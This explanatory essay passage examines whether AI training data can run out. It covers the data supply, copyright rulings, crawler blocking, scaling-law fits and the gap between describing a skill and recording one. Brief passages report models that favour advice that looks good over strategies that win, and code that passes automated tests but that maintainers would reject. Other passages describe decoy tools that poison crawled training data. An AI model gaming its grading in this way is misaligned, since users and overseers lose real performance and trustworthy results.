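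For most models, outsiders cannot check how the training data breaks down by language or subject. Islam and Zaman compared the documents for 41 model releases with 24 standard disclosure requirements. They found that 37 releases met the requirement on the size of the data, but only two met the one on its breakdown by language and three the one on its breakdown by subject. Disclosure doesn't reliably improve with time. Meta named its sources and gave their proportions for the first Llama model, but gave only broader categories for later ones. Alibaba had disclosed nothing about the training data for its August 2026 model when *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* came out.

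It is hard to say how text is spread over subjects. The known adjustments to training data mostly favour a few technical fields. MiniMax trained its M2 models on code, mathematics and science at well above their natural share of text, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and Microsoft shifted the later training stages of MAI-Base-1 in the same direction. Models were already strong in these subjects, and the answers are easy to check. Developers rarely describe a comparable effort for fields such as nursing or building maintenance, so a larger total amount of text may do little for the fields that started with the least.

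### Text that developers can't use

Much of the text that people write never reaches the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. Adding both to the indexed web could bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens. But training sets were growing so quickly that the extra text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

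They doubt that developers will get even that much out of it. Using private messages would seriously violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are likely to be worse training material than web pages. The messages also belong to rival companies, so no single developer could collect them all. The estimate doesn't cover company files, which most firms refuse to share.

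The law also limits the use of public text, but courts have not settled where those limits lie. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over about 500,000 books, roughly $3,000 each. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence, but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. At 100,000 words each, 500,000 books contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 30-trillion-token training set. Books matter much more for their quality than for their volume, so a ruling against their use would barely change the total.

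Website owners can also block crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking mainly withholds new text, because it does not remove older copies of a site from archives such as Common Crawl.

Some site owners serve crawlers decoy pages instead. A tool called Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from one of these mazes in 2025, and that one of those pages had ended up in FineWeb, a widely used open training set. The paper's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through only 3% of the archived maze pages. But a filter for programming data let through 93.6% of the code from another tool, Poison Fountain, although two thirds of the samples inspected had defects. Decoys make up a tiny share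 of the web, but these results suggest that filters are better at assessing how text looks than whether it is correct.

Ordinary machine-written text is a much larger problem for anyone counting. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Only some of that text reaches the web, but what does makes the number of pages a less reliable guide to how much people have written. DeepSeek's engineers already filtered mass-produced pages out of the data for *DeepSeek-V4*. For the next version, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), they also removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models, reasoning that such text mostly repeats what the training set already contains.

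Licences could make more text available, but little is known about how much they have added. DeepSeek says it uses licensed third-party data as well as public web pages, but its V4 technical report names none of the sources, according to The Decoder. Common Corpus shows roughly how much text a developer could collect while avoiding copyright disputes. Paper Notes' *Pretraining*, a page of research summaries, describes it as the largest legally licensed training set, at about 2 trillion tokens. Repeating the data, which Epoch AI counts as a three- to fivefold gain, would make it equivalent to 6 to 10 trillion tokens, which at best matches the training sets of 2024.

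## Telling a record of a skill from a description of it

A token count gives the same weight to a page of advice on negotiating and a page of transcript from a real negotiation, but a model learns different things from them. Much has been written about some subjects, but hardly any of it shows people doing the work, and more text of that kind does little to teach a model the skill.

### Advice, products, steps and outcomes

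A dataset can hold advice about a task, its finished product, the steps that someone took, or the outcome. For baking bread, the differences look like this:

| The dataset holds | Example | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A recipe book | Vocabulary, facts, rules, and how to give advice |
| Product | Photographs of loaves | What a finished loaf looks like |
| Steps | A film of the baker at work | What a baker does next in each situation |
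| Outcome | Which loaves collapsed and which sold | Which steps to prefer, if it also has the steps |

A model trained on a recipe book learns to predict what a cookery writer would write next, which isn't always what a baker would do next. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test based on investors' written rules, found that models could describe the checks Warren Buffett applies to a company but missed the order of the checks and the conditions for walking away.

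A model can learn more of a skill from finished products when those products are text. It can learn to write essays from finished essays, without the drafts, but it can at best learn to draw a loaf from photographs of loaves. Steps are the most direct thing to imitate, but a record of baking has to include what the baker saw as well as what the baker did, or the model can't learn when to stop kneading.

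An outcome alone doesn't show how it was achieved. But if a model can practise, outcomes can replace recorded steps. *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024) notes that AlphaZero learned chess without human games or much knowledge beyond the rules. It played against itself and learned from the results. It could do this because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, and nobody has a comparable simulator for the work of a bakery.

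### Reed's argument about missing records

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most tasks the training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps. Code is the main exception. A programmer's work consists of text, so a model that predicts the next line of a program is doing a small piece of the job. The same isn't true of predicting the next line of a president's biography, which only describes the job. Programmers store and share code on the website GitHub, but no equivalent site has records of how people close a funding round or negotiate with the Houthis.

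Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Another example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes persuasively about it, but Reed says Claude's training favours advice that looks good over strategies that win.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, because a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to program as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Reed thinks most skills are still in that position, and therefore doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce superintelligence. Reed calls the claims "bombastic" and the one about companies' data partly a guess, and doesn't measure how much of the text on any task is advice.

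Some researchers have tried to teach computers chess from commentary. *SentiMATE* (2019) collected moves with players' comments from chess websites, labelled 2,090 of the moves by whether the comment was favourable, and used these labels to train a model that judges moves. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023) set out to extract the moves that textbooks discuss and the author's opinion of them. Both projects used more than prose. SentiMATE had the moves themselves, and LEAP's design uses a chess engine to check that each extracted move is legal and to evaluate it.

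Language models show a similar weakness outside chess, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it with Gemma2 27B, a Google model, on a gambling problem. The player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, and has to try unfamiliar machines without wasting too many plays on bad ones. A textbook method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each machine a score, in its usual form

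average payout + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

where *t* is the number of plays so far and *n* is the number on that machine. The player then picks the highest score. After 22 plays, a machine that has paid 0.6 on average over 20 of them scores about 1.16. One that has paid 0.5 over the other two scores about 2.26, so the method picks the less familiar machine. Gemma wrote out the method and calculated the scores, and 89% of its calculations pointed to the right machine. It often failed to choose that machine, however.

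*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found the same problem in agents that keep written notes on strategy. One agent correctly explained in its notes why it should keep many legal moves available, but it didn't count them when choosing a move, and lost 25 to 11.

The gap between describing a strategy and carrying it out seems to shrink as models improve. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on problems about where competing firms should locate, with 135 judgements for each model. The published percentages imply that GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy 37 times but carried one out only once, while the newer GPT-5-mini described one 36 times and carried one out 20 times. OpenAI used RL to train GPT-5-mini to reason, so practice on other problems may have helped it carry out strategies, but the experiment can't separate that from other differences between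 the models.

### Where text about a skill has been enough

Reed's exception covers more than code. Translation, legal drafting, advertising copy and customer support by typed chat are also done in words, so a large archive of text contains finished examples of this work, and sometimes drafts. Reed accepts some of these cases, and they don't contradict the argument, because the model has learned from examples of the work itself.

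A harder test is to find a skill that a model learned from descriptions alone. The closest examples are methods that a computer can run. A model may lose track of the pieces when it works through a board game without running code, but it can write the method as a program and have other software execute it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that commercial chatbots sometimes do this. A complete description is enough for such skills.

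Srivastava's construction-finance tests give less clear evidence. The strongest open model passed two thirds of the tasks on an average attempt, although public text must contain very few step-by-step records of that work. Advice and a general ability to use software may have been enough, but the developers may have privately trained the model on similar tasks.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, suspect that language models achieve some apparent successes because people have since written the answer down. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trivialised version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle. Models solved it about a year later, which Collins and Thorne attribute to new human discussion of the puzzle or to manual fixes, though better reasoning could also explain it.

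### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The idea that there is more to a skill than its description is much older than language models. *Tacit Knowing*, by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how she does it. Studies of her movements might identify some of the parts, but a pupil who had learned every part would still have to discover how to coordinate them. A teacher's instructions also leave something for the pupil to work out. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thinks the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it to patients.

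In one of his examples, the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. This suggests that recordings can capture things nobody has described in words, in this case the way the man moved.

Economists used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work and not others. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because they could write down its rules, but nobody could write down the rules for recognising a face. In his lecture *LAIbor Economics*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) uses the same distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. A network can learn from a record of an expert's work even if the expert can't explain the rules.

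Film, sensor readings and logs of someone's actions can carry tacit knowledge without a verbal explanation. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* misses this difference between a record and a description when it argues that people must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can learn it. That is roughly true of a model trained only on documents about the work.

How well recording works depends on why the knowledge is tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

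Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because of circumstances. Collins gives two typical reasons in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers: someone is keeping a secret, or an expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told. He first studied scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser, and much of what they had to learn from each other in person was relational. Interviews and recordings can capture this knowledge if the experts agree.

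Some evidence suggests that software can pass such knowledge on. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices gained most and the most skilled agents hardly gained, as one would expect if the assistant was spreading what the best agents already did. The first version of the paper calls this "potentially tacit knowledge", while a later version calls it "best practices". The change is sensible, since the result doesn't show whether the best agents could have explained their methods.

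Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle describe it in full. Cameras and motion sensors can record much of it, but ordinary video misses force and touch. In Polanyi's example, a doctor taps a patient's chest and judges the result by feel as well as by ear. A robot's body differs from a person's, so it may need different movements, which it could find if it can practise and measure the result.

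Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest case, because it belongs to a group and changes with it. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that it can't judge how irregular an acceptable loaf can be, because that depends on what people accept. He thinks nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

In a case Collins and Thorne describe, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard method of detection, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, something about the style was off, and the paper resembled old attacks on relativity. The mutual citation could perhaps be turned into an index, but it would be hard to say how much was too much. Collins and Thorne argue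 that physicists learn such judgements largely by talking within closed groups, and that models don't have access to those conversations.

That is partly a problem of access, since physicists could record their meetings. Collins's career suggests that the recordings would be useful. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts how he spent years among these physicists and learned to discuss their work on their terms without becoming a physicist, an ability he calls interactional expertise. If talk can teach a sociologist to discuss physics, recorded talk might teach a model some of the same judgement, though it wouldn't teach either of them to align a detector.

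Models have also already learned some collective knowledge, including grammar and many conventions of politeness. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal state causes all the behaviour that the rule would predict, even if nobody can state the rule. The best case against recording is therefore that group standards keep changing, so any archive goes out of date unless someone keeps adding to it.

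Published text also leaves out many of the ideas a group rejects. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had drawn from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The finding in the title is unsurprising if models learn mostly from papers, because researchers seldom publish ideas they dropped after five minutes' discussion.

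### Results that are late, unclear or don't exist yet

Some skills are hard to learn even from a complete record of the steps, because the outcome comes late and is hard to trace to particular steps. A chief executive makes thousands of decisions, and the company may fail years later because of a competitor or a recession. A parent might have to wait 20 years to see how a child turned out.

Suppose a management habit raises a company's chance of lasting ten years from 50% to 52%. A standard rule of thumb for designing experiments gives the number of companies needed in each group to detect a difference *δ* around a probability *p*:

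*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*² = 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 10,000

So a researcher would need about 10,000 companies with the habit and 10,000 without, assigned at random, to learn about one habit.

Public policy has the same difficulty, even with much better data. Brookings describes a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, with 668 estimated effects. The programmes' recorded features and the state of the economy explained only about 30% of the variation in those effects. The article suggests that practitioners' tacit skill might account for some of the rest, but measurement error and missing variables could too.

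The best reply is that people don't learn these skills from final outcomes either. Parents raise only a few children, so they rely on advice and on quick signals, such as whether the crying stops. Managers see customers complain long before a company fails. A developer could likewise split the job into parts with faster feedback, or pay experts to grade each step. Past companies are useful too, since their ten-year outcomes are already known. But quick signals can mislead, because giving a child sweets also stops the crying, and expert graders may share the same mistaken beliefs about what works.

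Reed also makes a more fundamental claim, that a market reveals what people want through what they do. The essay calls this idea Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but credits it to Ludwig von Mises. Until a restaurant opens, nobody knows whether the neighbourhood will like it, perhaps not even the diners. A simulator can't supply that information, however intelligent its designer, because the information doesn't exist yet. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but the other players' moves make his plans useless within about five minutes.

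The claim seems right about the information but applies less to the skill, since human restaurateurs also open without the missing data. A good one notices which dishes come back half eaten and changes the menu. Forethought expects future AI to learn jobs this way, if necessary by shadowing the one person who does a particular job. Reed doubts that developers could build such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The dispute is then about sample efficiency and transfer, though even a perfect learner would have to open the restaurant to get the missing data.

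### A checklist for any skill

1. Is the work itself made of text or files that people keep?
2. Does the record show the steps, including mistakes and what the worker saw?
3. Does it include the outcome, and is that outcome quick and easy to trace to particular steps?
4. Which parts are unspoken by circumstance, bodily or social, and could someone record them?
5. Does success depend on information that appears only when people act?

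**Programming** does well on the first two questions, except that records of planning and discussion are missing. Automated tests give quick results, but they don't measure whether code meets social standards for good code. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that passed the automatic grading on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. Little in programming depends on information that doesn't exist yet, except whether anyone will want the program.

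**Negotiation** has plenty of written advice and many signed contracts, but few public transcripts of the bargaining. Email negotiations leave better records, but companies usually keep them private. The agreed price is known immediately, but it doesn't show whether the other side would have paid more. Some of the missing knowledge is secret, and some is bodily and social, such as tone of voice and a sense of what would cause offence. Making an offer also changes what the other side wants, so old transcripts can't contain every response. Recordings would help a great deal, but a model would probably also need practice negotiating with people.

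**Nursing** has textbooks and patient charts. A chart lists readings, drugs and some actions, but rarely why a nurse checked again on a patient whose readings were normal. Nurses could explain some of what they notice if someone asked at the right moment. Some outcomes appear within minutes, such as a drop in blood pressure after a drug, but recovery depends on many people and on the disease. Recording how a nurse finds a vein by touch would require sensors as well as video, and how a nurse calms a frightened patient depends on how the patient responds. Text covers much of the knowledge nurses study, but little of what they do with their hands or say at the bedside.

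## Estimating how much data a skill requires

Nobody has measured how much data a model needs for each activity on O*NET's list. Researchers have good measurements of how a model's average loss falls as its whole training set grows. Fewer studies have measured how often a single fact or concept has to appear before a model gets it right. That is closer to the question about skills, but facts and concepts are much simpler than skills.

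### A formula for the average loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is from having finite data. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because β is only 0.28, halving the data term takes 2<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 12, times as many tokens.

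The researchers wanted to know how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. At the best split, shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer changes the loss, which happens when

α × *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" mainly recommends increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests.

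The published constants don't actually agree with the 20-to-1 rule. For Chinchilla, the left side of the balance comes to 0.028 and the right side to 0.046, which suggests that the model needed more data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to the fitting procedure. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made matters worse. The new fit was

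*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

With these constants, both sides of the balance come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the 20-to-1 rule still holds even though the formula behind it had to change. The constants are still uncertain. The standard error on *B* is 1,293, more than half its value.

### Why developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

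The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. Smaller models cost less per token to run, so developers train them on much more data than the rule recommends. The ratios below come from the Chinchilla paper, *Agentic Large Language Models*, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) and the Qwen3-8B figures given earlier.

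| Model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 286 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 889 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 1,875 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 4,500 |

Such cases are common. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the ratio of training tokens to parameters for 257 models. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 per active parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds another reason to prefer small models. Users increasingly have a model attempt a problem many times, and each attempt takes less compute with a small model.

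The amount of data developers use is therefore a poor guide to the amount they need. By the re-fitted formula, Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion tokens bring the two reducible terms down to a total of about 0.196. A model with 38 billion parameters could reach the same total with only 0.73 trillion tokens. It would take a tenth of the training compute and a fiftieth of the data, but each token would cost almost five times as much to generate. (The constants come from older and smaller training runs on different text, so these figures are rough.)

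### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token, so an enormous model might make up for a shortage of data. The formula gives a limit on how far this could go.

1. Start from a compute-optimal model, and call its data term *b*. The balance condition makes its parameter term (β/α) × *b*, so the two terms add up to *b* × (1 + β/α).
2. Let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term falls to zero.
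3. The data term can now rise to *b* × (1 + β/α) with no change in the loss.
4. The data term is proportional to *D*<sup>−β</sup>, so the number of tokens can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>.

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82<sup>3.57</sup>, or about 8.5. The result doesn't depend on *E*, *A* or *B*, and later fits give similar answers. The most recent fit in the table, from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), used models of 14 to 600 million parameters.

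| Fit | α | β | Saving in data with infinite parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

Across the 95% intervals that Qin and colleagues give for the two exponents, the saving in data stays between about 6-fold and 13-fold. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in model size. With the 2022 constants, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal one needs 3.7 times less data, one a hundred times larger needs 6 times less, and one a thousand times larger needs 7.3 times less but takes about 137 times the original compute to train.

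*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses this argument against the idea that larger models will eventually learn as efficiently as people. It estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient, so a tenfold saving in data would barely help. The argument is sound, but the factor of ten depends on which model one starts from. Qwen3-8B is very far from compute-optimal. By the re-fitted formula, an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 0.1 trillion tokens, roughly 350 times fewer than Qwen3-8B used. Most of that saving comes from undoing the decision to train a small model on a great deal of data.

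A more serious problem is that the formula may have the wrong form when data is scarce. It adds the two terms, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained five sizes of model on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, with repeats, and found that extra data helped larger models more. One of the alternative laws it tested makes the loss depend on parameters and data jointly. Under that law, the derivation above gives a saving of only about 2 times if each token is used once. The paper's best-fitting law has an extra parameter that would change this figure. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, but the results suggest that a saving of 8.5 times could be too high.

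Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, approached the limit directly by training increasingly large models on the same 200 million tokens. With standard settings, the larger models eventually got worse because they memorised the training text. After the team tuned the training to prevent this, the loss fell as model size increased, along a curve that levelled off at 3.43. A model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of that value, which is the loss the curve predicts for an infinitely large model.

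### What the average hides

None of these figures applies to a single skill. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing how to check an invoice for a day cap, and a model without the skill has a loss 5 higher on those tokens. Learning the skill would lower the average loss by only 0.000005. Kim and colleagues found that their estimates of the lowest achievable loss varied by up to 0.02 when they repeated the training with different random seeds, so a model could gain or lose a few thousand such skills without a detectable change in its average loss.

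A model that predicts text better on average can still do worse on even large categories of text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of text. Chinchilla predicted most of them better, but Jurassic-1 did better on mathematics problems and on chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system.

Most of the average loss also comes from tokens that are hard to predict, whether or not they matter. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked at the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. Some of those are probably names and numbers that no reader could guess, however skilled.

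### How often a fact or concept has to appear

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If that rate held, reaching 95% would take another four tenfold increases, or about 100 million documents for each fact.

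Frequent facts might be easier for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents. Its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell. They also found that frequency mattered less when a model could look up documents while answering.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as species of bird or models of aircraft, appeared in five sets of captioned images, and tested 34 models on them. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by a constant factor. If improving from 40% to 50% took ten times as many examples, for instance, improving from 50% to 60% would take ten times as many again. The pattern remained after they controlled for how similar the training images were to the test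 images.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, controlled the number of exposures by training small models on invented biographies. After seeing each fact about 1,000 times, the models stored around 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored half as much. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses the same method to study questions that require chaining several facts. To make sure its models had memorised everything, the team trained them on a total of 39.3 billion tokens, repeating 60 to 396 million distinct tokens between 100 and 655 times.

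Facts probably need more exposures than most skills do. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but an accountant who has reconciled a hundred invoices can mostly work out how to do the next one. Many jobs also involve arbitrary details, such as which supplier bills in advance or which drug comes in two similar boxes, and the results on facts should be a fair guide to how many exposures those details need. Today's larger models may need fewer exposures than BLOOM did. It is also often easier to give a model access to the files that contain such details than to train it on them.

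### If the frequency of skills follows a power law

Michaud and colleagues offer a simple model that connects the average loss to individual skills. They assume that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. Each piece is a fact or skill that the network has either learned or not learned. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and the model assumes that these frequencies follow a power law. If the pieces run from the most common to the rarest, the share of examples that use the *k*-th piece is

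*p*<sub>*k*</sub> ∝ *k*<sup>−(1+*a*)</sup>

where *a* is a positive number. The network learns a piece once the training data includes some fixed number of examples of it, *τ*. A dataset of *D* examples contains about *D* × *p*<sub>*k*</sub> examples of piece *k*, so the rarest piece it can teach is the one for which *D* × *p*<sub>*n*</sub> = *τ*. Rearranging gives

*D* ∝ *τ* × *n*<sup>1+*a*</sup>

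To learn ten times as many skills, a network therefore needs 10<sup>1+*a*</sup> times as much data. With *a* = 0.5, this is about 32 times as much.

The same assumptions explain how the average loss can look smooth while individual skills are learned suddenly. The remaining reducible loss is proportional to *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>. With *a* = 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues took from the Pythia family of open models, learning ten times as many skills cuts this loss by only 17%.

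The paper tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required the network to predict whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with *a* = 0.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on each subtask dropped sharply after a plateau, while the average loss followed the predicted curve.

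The exponent is much less certain for real language. Each row below gives a value of *a* calculated from a different measurement, assuming the model is right.

| Source of the exponent | *a* | Data for ten times as many skills |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against size for the Pythia models | 0.083 | 12 times |
| Loss against data for infinitely large models, from Xu and colleagues | 0.14 | 14 times |
| Sizes of groups of similar predictions in a small Pythia model | 0.24 | 17 times |
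| β in the re-fitted Chinchilla formula | 0.58 | 38 times |

So 0.5 is an illustrative value from the upper part of the range. The spread is also evidence against the simplest version of the model, under which all four rows should agree. That version predicts β = α/(1 + α), which is about 0.26 for the re-fitted α, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.37.

Several of the other assumptions are doubtful too, as Michaud and colleagues mostly acknowledge:

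- **Skills are separate and all-or-nothing.** On most real tokens, the loss improved at several sizes of model rather than at one. That could mean that each token depends on many small skills, or that learning is gradual after all.
- **Every skill needs the same number of examples.** Learning a polite way to end an email surely takes fewer examples than learning to design a bridge. If rare skills are also harder, the total grows faster than *n*<sup>1+*a*</sup>.
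- **Skills don't help each other.** Transfer would reduce the total, but some skills also depend on others, so a rare prerequisite could hold back a more common skill.
- **Parameters can't make up for data.** In the model, whichever is scarcer sets the limit. In practice a larger network learns more from the same data.
- **Data arrives in its natural proportions.** A developer who needs examples of a rare skill doesn't have to wait for them to turn up in a larger crawl of the web.

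The last assumption greatly affects the estimate. If *a* = 0.5, the rarest of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities would account for about one example in 245,000. If each activity needs 1,000 examples, an untargeted dataset would therefore need 245 million to cover the list. A targeted dataset, with exactly 1,000 examples of each activity, would need about 2.1 million. For the 18,838 tasks, which are about nine times as numerous, a targeted dataset would need about nine times as many examples (18.8 million), but an untargeted one would need about 27 times as many (6.7 billion).

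These numbers are invented, except for the lengths of the lists, but they help explain why developers pay for demonstrations and RL environments instead of relying on ever larger web crawls.

### Long tasks give fewer scores

All the estimates so far treat examples as having a fixed size. When a model learns by practice, the size of an example depends on how long the model works before it gets a score. In pretraining it gets a score after every token, but in RL it might write 10,000 tokens to reconcile an invoice and then get a single pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable. If the model passes a task 1% of the time, each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average.

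A single score also doesn't show which steps contributed to it. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each adds an independent random amount to the final score. To tell whether a change at one step helps, the learner has to average out the variation from the others, which takes a number of attempts proportional to *T*. Each attempt is *T* steps long, so the total practice grows as *T*<sup>2</sup>, and a task ten times as long takes 100 times the practice. If a verifier scores every step, the number of attempts needed doesn't depend on *T*, and the total practice grows only in proportion to *T*.

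Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built this into a well-known 2020 forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI means transformative AI). She defined a task's effective horizon as the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. This can be much shorter than the task if useful feedback comes early, or much longer if the result is noisy. The management habit from the previous section, which needed 20,000 companies and ten years to evaluate, has an effective horizon of 200,000 company-years.

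Cotra estimated how many data points a model of a given size would need and multiplied that number by the effective horizon. Since she didn't know which horizon would apply, she considered a short range of 1 to 1,000 seconds, a medium range up to a million seconds (about 12 days) and a long range up to a billion seconds (about 32 years). The shortest and longest horizons differ by a factor of a billion, and which one applies was one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

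Later evidence has favoured short horizons. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short horizons was more likely to be enough. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time, yet they can do much longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated that the best model then available had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and newer models have gone well beyond it. Unlike Cotra's measure, METR's describes what a model can do after training, not how much practice it needed. But if every hour-long skill had required millions of separately scored hours, progress would probably have been much slower.

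Part of the explanation is that pretraining makes each step more reliable before RL begins. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 169 attempts, so RL has few successes to reinforce. At 99% per step, it succeeds about once in three attempts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* notes that RL only works if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer, and that developers buy large numbers of expert demonstrations to give it that chance.

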